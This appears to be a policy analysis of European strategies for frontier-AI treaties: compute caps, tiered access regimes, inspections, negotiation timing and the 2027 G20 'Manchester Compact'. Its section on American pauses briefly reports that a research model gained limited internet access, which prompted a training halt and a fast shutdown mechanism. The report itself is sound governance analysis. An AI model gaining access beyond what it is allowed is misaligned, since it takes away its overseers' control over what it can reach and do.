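Paying Mistral's owners would achieve less. The American government could afford the roughly €21 billion the company is worth, but the French state mainly wants a supplier that Washington can't switch off, and compensating shareholders would not give it one.

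### What Europe could do instead

An offer has to beat what Europe could get by refusing. The most ambitious alternative is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years and expects it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The ideal group would be the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, though Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer their own deals with Washington.

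The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. They would cost about $180 billion at the price Mistral paid for its GB300s. If they used as much power per chip as Mistral's French site, they would need nearly 10 gigawatts, about ten times the company's target for 2030. If only the EU and Canada paid, in proportion to their economies, France's share would be around $18 billion a year, roughly a quarter of its defence budget.

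Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a model with no clear business case, and Washington could withhold the chips and the American coding agents that the engineers would need at first. Leicht proposes responding with a threat to cut off supplies of ASML machines and South Korean memory, but the Dutch experience suggests that Europe would struggle to withstand the retaliation.

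A perfect guarantee would therefore be worth at most the $500 billion to the group. Governments that don't expect to build the model will instead compare an offer with their present arrangement. If they refuse today, they can still rent American models, keep Mistral's as a fallback and change their minds later. They lose very little by refusing, so a tiered offer has to be clearly better. Another long cut-off would make the joint project more attractive and lead Europeans to demand more in return for their consent. Delay has the opposite effect, because it makes the project more expensive and gives Washington a reason to let talks drag on.

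### Three draft offers

#### A universal cap with inspections

1. No party may train a model with more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The council lowers this cap every year as algorithms improve.
2. The limits take effect once the United States and China have both ratified the treaty and inspectors have counted their large clusters.
3. A European inspectorate checks sites in the EU, and the treaty's inspectors verify its findings.
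4. Armed forces obey the cap and declare their AI chips and electricity supply, but keep their data secret.
5. France has a permanent seat on the council. Raising the cap requires the consent of every permanent member.

The yearly reduction matters more than the starting figure. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the cap has to fall to 1.7 × 10^26 after one year, 5.6 × 10^25 after two and 1.9 × 10^25 after three to hold capabilities steady. The last figure is about what Mistral used for Large 4. The American companies would gradually lose the advantage of having more chips, which should appeal to the French government.

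Before it signs, a French government should know that a falling cap would also make it harder to keep inspections of military sites light. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 45 years to reach the first cap but only about 20 months to reach the third year's cap. By then, inspectors would need operating records as well as chip counts.

#### A tiered regime with guaranteed access

1. European members may not train a model with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest American run.
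2. American companies install every frontier model at a European-run site within 30 days of its US release. A European authority holds the keys.
3. If a model is more than 60 days late, the European limit lapses until it arrives.
4. American suppliers deliver the chips for all seven gigafactories before the limit takes effect.
5. The limit does not cover AI built into weapons.

If the largest American run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Mistral could use 5 × 10^25, at least two and a half times what Large 4 took. At the usual growth in training compute, a limit of one tenth of the largest run would put Mistral about 17 months behind. It is deliberately this high because, at 10^24 FLOP, Europe's best engineers would leave and the third clause would be no threat to anyone.

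#### A tiered regime in which Europe helps to supervise

1. European members accept the same limit of a tenth.
2. France, Germany and the Netherlands join the United States on a supervisory board. American companies need the approval of at least two European members before they exceed the size of their largest previous run.
3. A European centre tests each new model before its developer uses it internally, and reports to all board members at the same time.
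4. The EU admits only models with the centre's certificate, and companies must offer them to Europeans on the same terms as to Americans.
5. The board receives ASML's delivery records.

Under this offer the models stay on American servers, which Washington would find much easier to accept than copies in Europe.

#### The test

| Condition | Universal cap | Tiered, with access | Tiered, with supervision |
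|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on Mistral | Good. It can keep growing while its rivals stop. | Poor. It survives as a fallback but can never lead. | Poor. It has the same limit and gets no chips in return. |
| Effect on public computing | Good. The gigafactories can do almost everything planned for them. | Good. They gain chips and American models to run. | Fair. They can open as planned but gain nothing. |
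| Who must sign | Very hard. It needs the United States, China, the EU and, for military sites, the member states. | Moderate. It can start without China. | Hard. Washington has to let Europeans block American training runs. |
| French status | Good. France has equal limits and a veto over raising them. | Poor. A treaty makes France's lower rank official. | Fair. France has a lower technical rank but real power over the leaders. |
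| Military needs | Good at first. French forces lose little if their rivals obey, though inspections grow stricter. | Fair. Local copies could serve the forces if suppliers allow military use. | Poor. Secret work cannot run on American servers. |
| Trust in Washington | Moderate. Inspectors can detect a breach, but cannot stop an American withdrawal. | Moderate. Copies and chips remain after a quarrel, but new models may not come. | High. One order could end access, as in June 2026. |

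The universal cap is the best of the three for Europe and the hardest to obtain. Leicht doubts that the United States would accept any equal slowdown, because it has bet its strategy on advanced AI and China would use the time to catch up in chipmaking. This is a serious objection to a cap that covers only training. Inspectors could reduce the problem by counting Chinese chips as they leave the factory, but could not remove it. A serious accident would do more to persuade the United States than any concession Europe can offer.

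The supervision offer does worst, even though it gives France a more dignified role, because Europe would have votes but no model of its own to fall back on. Adding the local copies and chips from the access offer would mostly fix this. France would probably still refuse the combined version today, but Germany, Poland and the Baltic states would find it much harder to dismiss, and France alone cannot block a qualified majority in the Council.

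### Whom to approach first

A proposal for a universal cap should go to France first. France is likely to reject a text that others have already settled, and its permanent seat on the UN Security Council gives it a reason to help write the rules. The Netherlands should also join early, because it controls ASML's export licences and signed both autumn declarations on frontier models. For a tiered regime, it would be better to start with Germany, whose votes would decide whether France could form a blocking minority.

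In either case, a negotiator cannot leave Brussels until last, because the Commission needs time to obtain a mandate. But negotiating only with Brussels would leave French status and military sites unsettled.

| Date | Event | Use for an offer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Find out which tests Washington would accept |
| Early 2027 | Choice of gigafactory consortia | Write future compute limits into the contracts |
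| February 2027 | EU leaders return to AI governance | Seek agreement on a mandate |
| Spring 2027 | French presidential election | Brief the candidates and avoid a signing ceremony |
| Second quarter of 2027 | EFAI due to start | Propose joint safety research |
| 27 and 28 November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | Agree on tests and incident reports |

### The French election

Macron's term ends in mid-May 2027. He could sign a treaty before then, but under the French constitution a treaty that changes French law or commits public money needs parliament's approval before ratification. Ratification would almost certainly fall to his successor. Signing in the last weeks of a campaign would also give every rival a reason to promise to cancel the treaty.

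Waiting until September would allow about ten more points of progress at the frontier. Before the election, French and British experts could still do work that does not need the president's signature. They could try counting the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, with Mistral's consent, and agree on how to measure a training run. Candidates from left to right responded to the June cut-off by calling for more French AI, so a negotiator should show each of them the figures for Mistral under a universal cap. If any candidate could describe the draft as the end of Mistral, it will probably not survive the campaign.

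### The Manchester Compact

Britain presides over the G20 in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

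Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. In an exchange with MPs published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quoted a letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute warned that companies already use AI to build their next models, and that how far this will go is highly uncertain. Leicht considers a general ban on superintelligence too vague to apply, and would instead ban closed loops in which AI keeps improving AI. The first guardrail could lead to such a ban, but the announced wording sets no limit on capability or compute.

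The compact will have strong opponents. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) notes that President Trump rejects global AI rules, and Britain would not want to endanger the AI defence partnership it is building with the United States. In North Carolina in September, G20 members issued a very different text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity and industrial growth. On 4 December the Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions and divisions inside the British government as obstacles. Britain has also put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it would be asking others for promises it has not yet written into British law.

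France should be easier to persuade. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Burnham set out his plans for AI standards on the call that produced the Paris Call. The two texts overlap on evaluation and incident reporting. But the Netherlands is not a G20 member, so it would need an invitation if ASML's records were to be used.

The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so Manchester is the wrong place to seek a cap. It could be a good place to agree on common tests and a common format for incident reports, which a smaller group could then use in a binding treaty. The AI Security Institute has promised details of new standards before the Miami meeting. A negotiator should check whether the standards specify what a developer must do when a model fails.

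### The American pauses

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said it can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

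These pauses show that frontier companies can stop and that a mandatory shutdown after a failed test would be practical, but not that the companies would stop for long or for a foreign government. The frontier usually advances less than two points in six weeks, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

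January is too soon for any treaty, but the company might still agree to let European evaluators confirm, at the next pause, that its large clusters have stopped training. This smaller request would place little burden on the company and would give inspectors their first practice on a real halt.

### Early signs of failure

- A year after the signing ceremony, the United States, China or France has still not ratified.
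- Governments widen the military exclusion from AI built into weapons to "national security" in general, or companies move their largest training runs onto defence contracts.
- American companies stop releasing their best models and use them only internally, so that they owe Europe no copy.
- The European copy does worse than the American version of the same model. Running the same tests on both every month would reveal this.
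- Chip deliveries slip while the European limit stays in force.
- European board members receive test results after Washington has already acted on them.
- Senior researchers leave Mistral and EFAI for American laboratories, which would make Europe's threat to resume training empty.
- The council postpones the yearly reduction of the cap.
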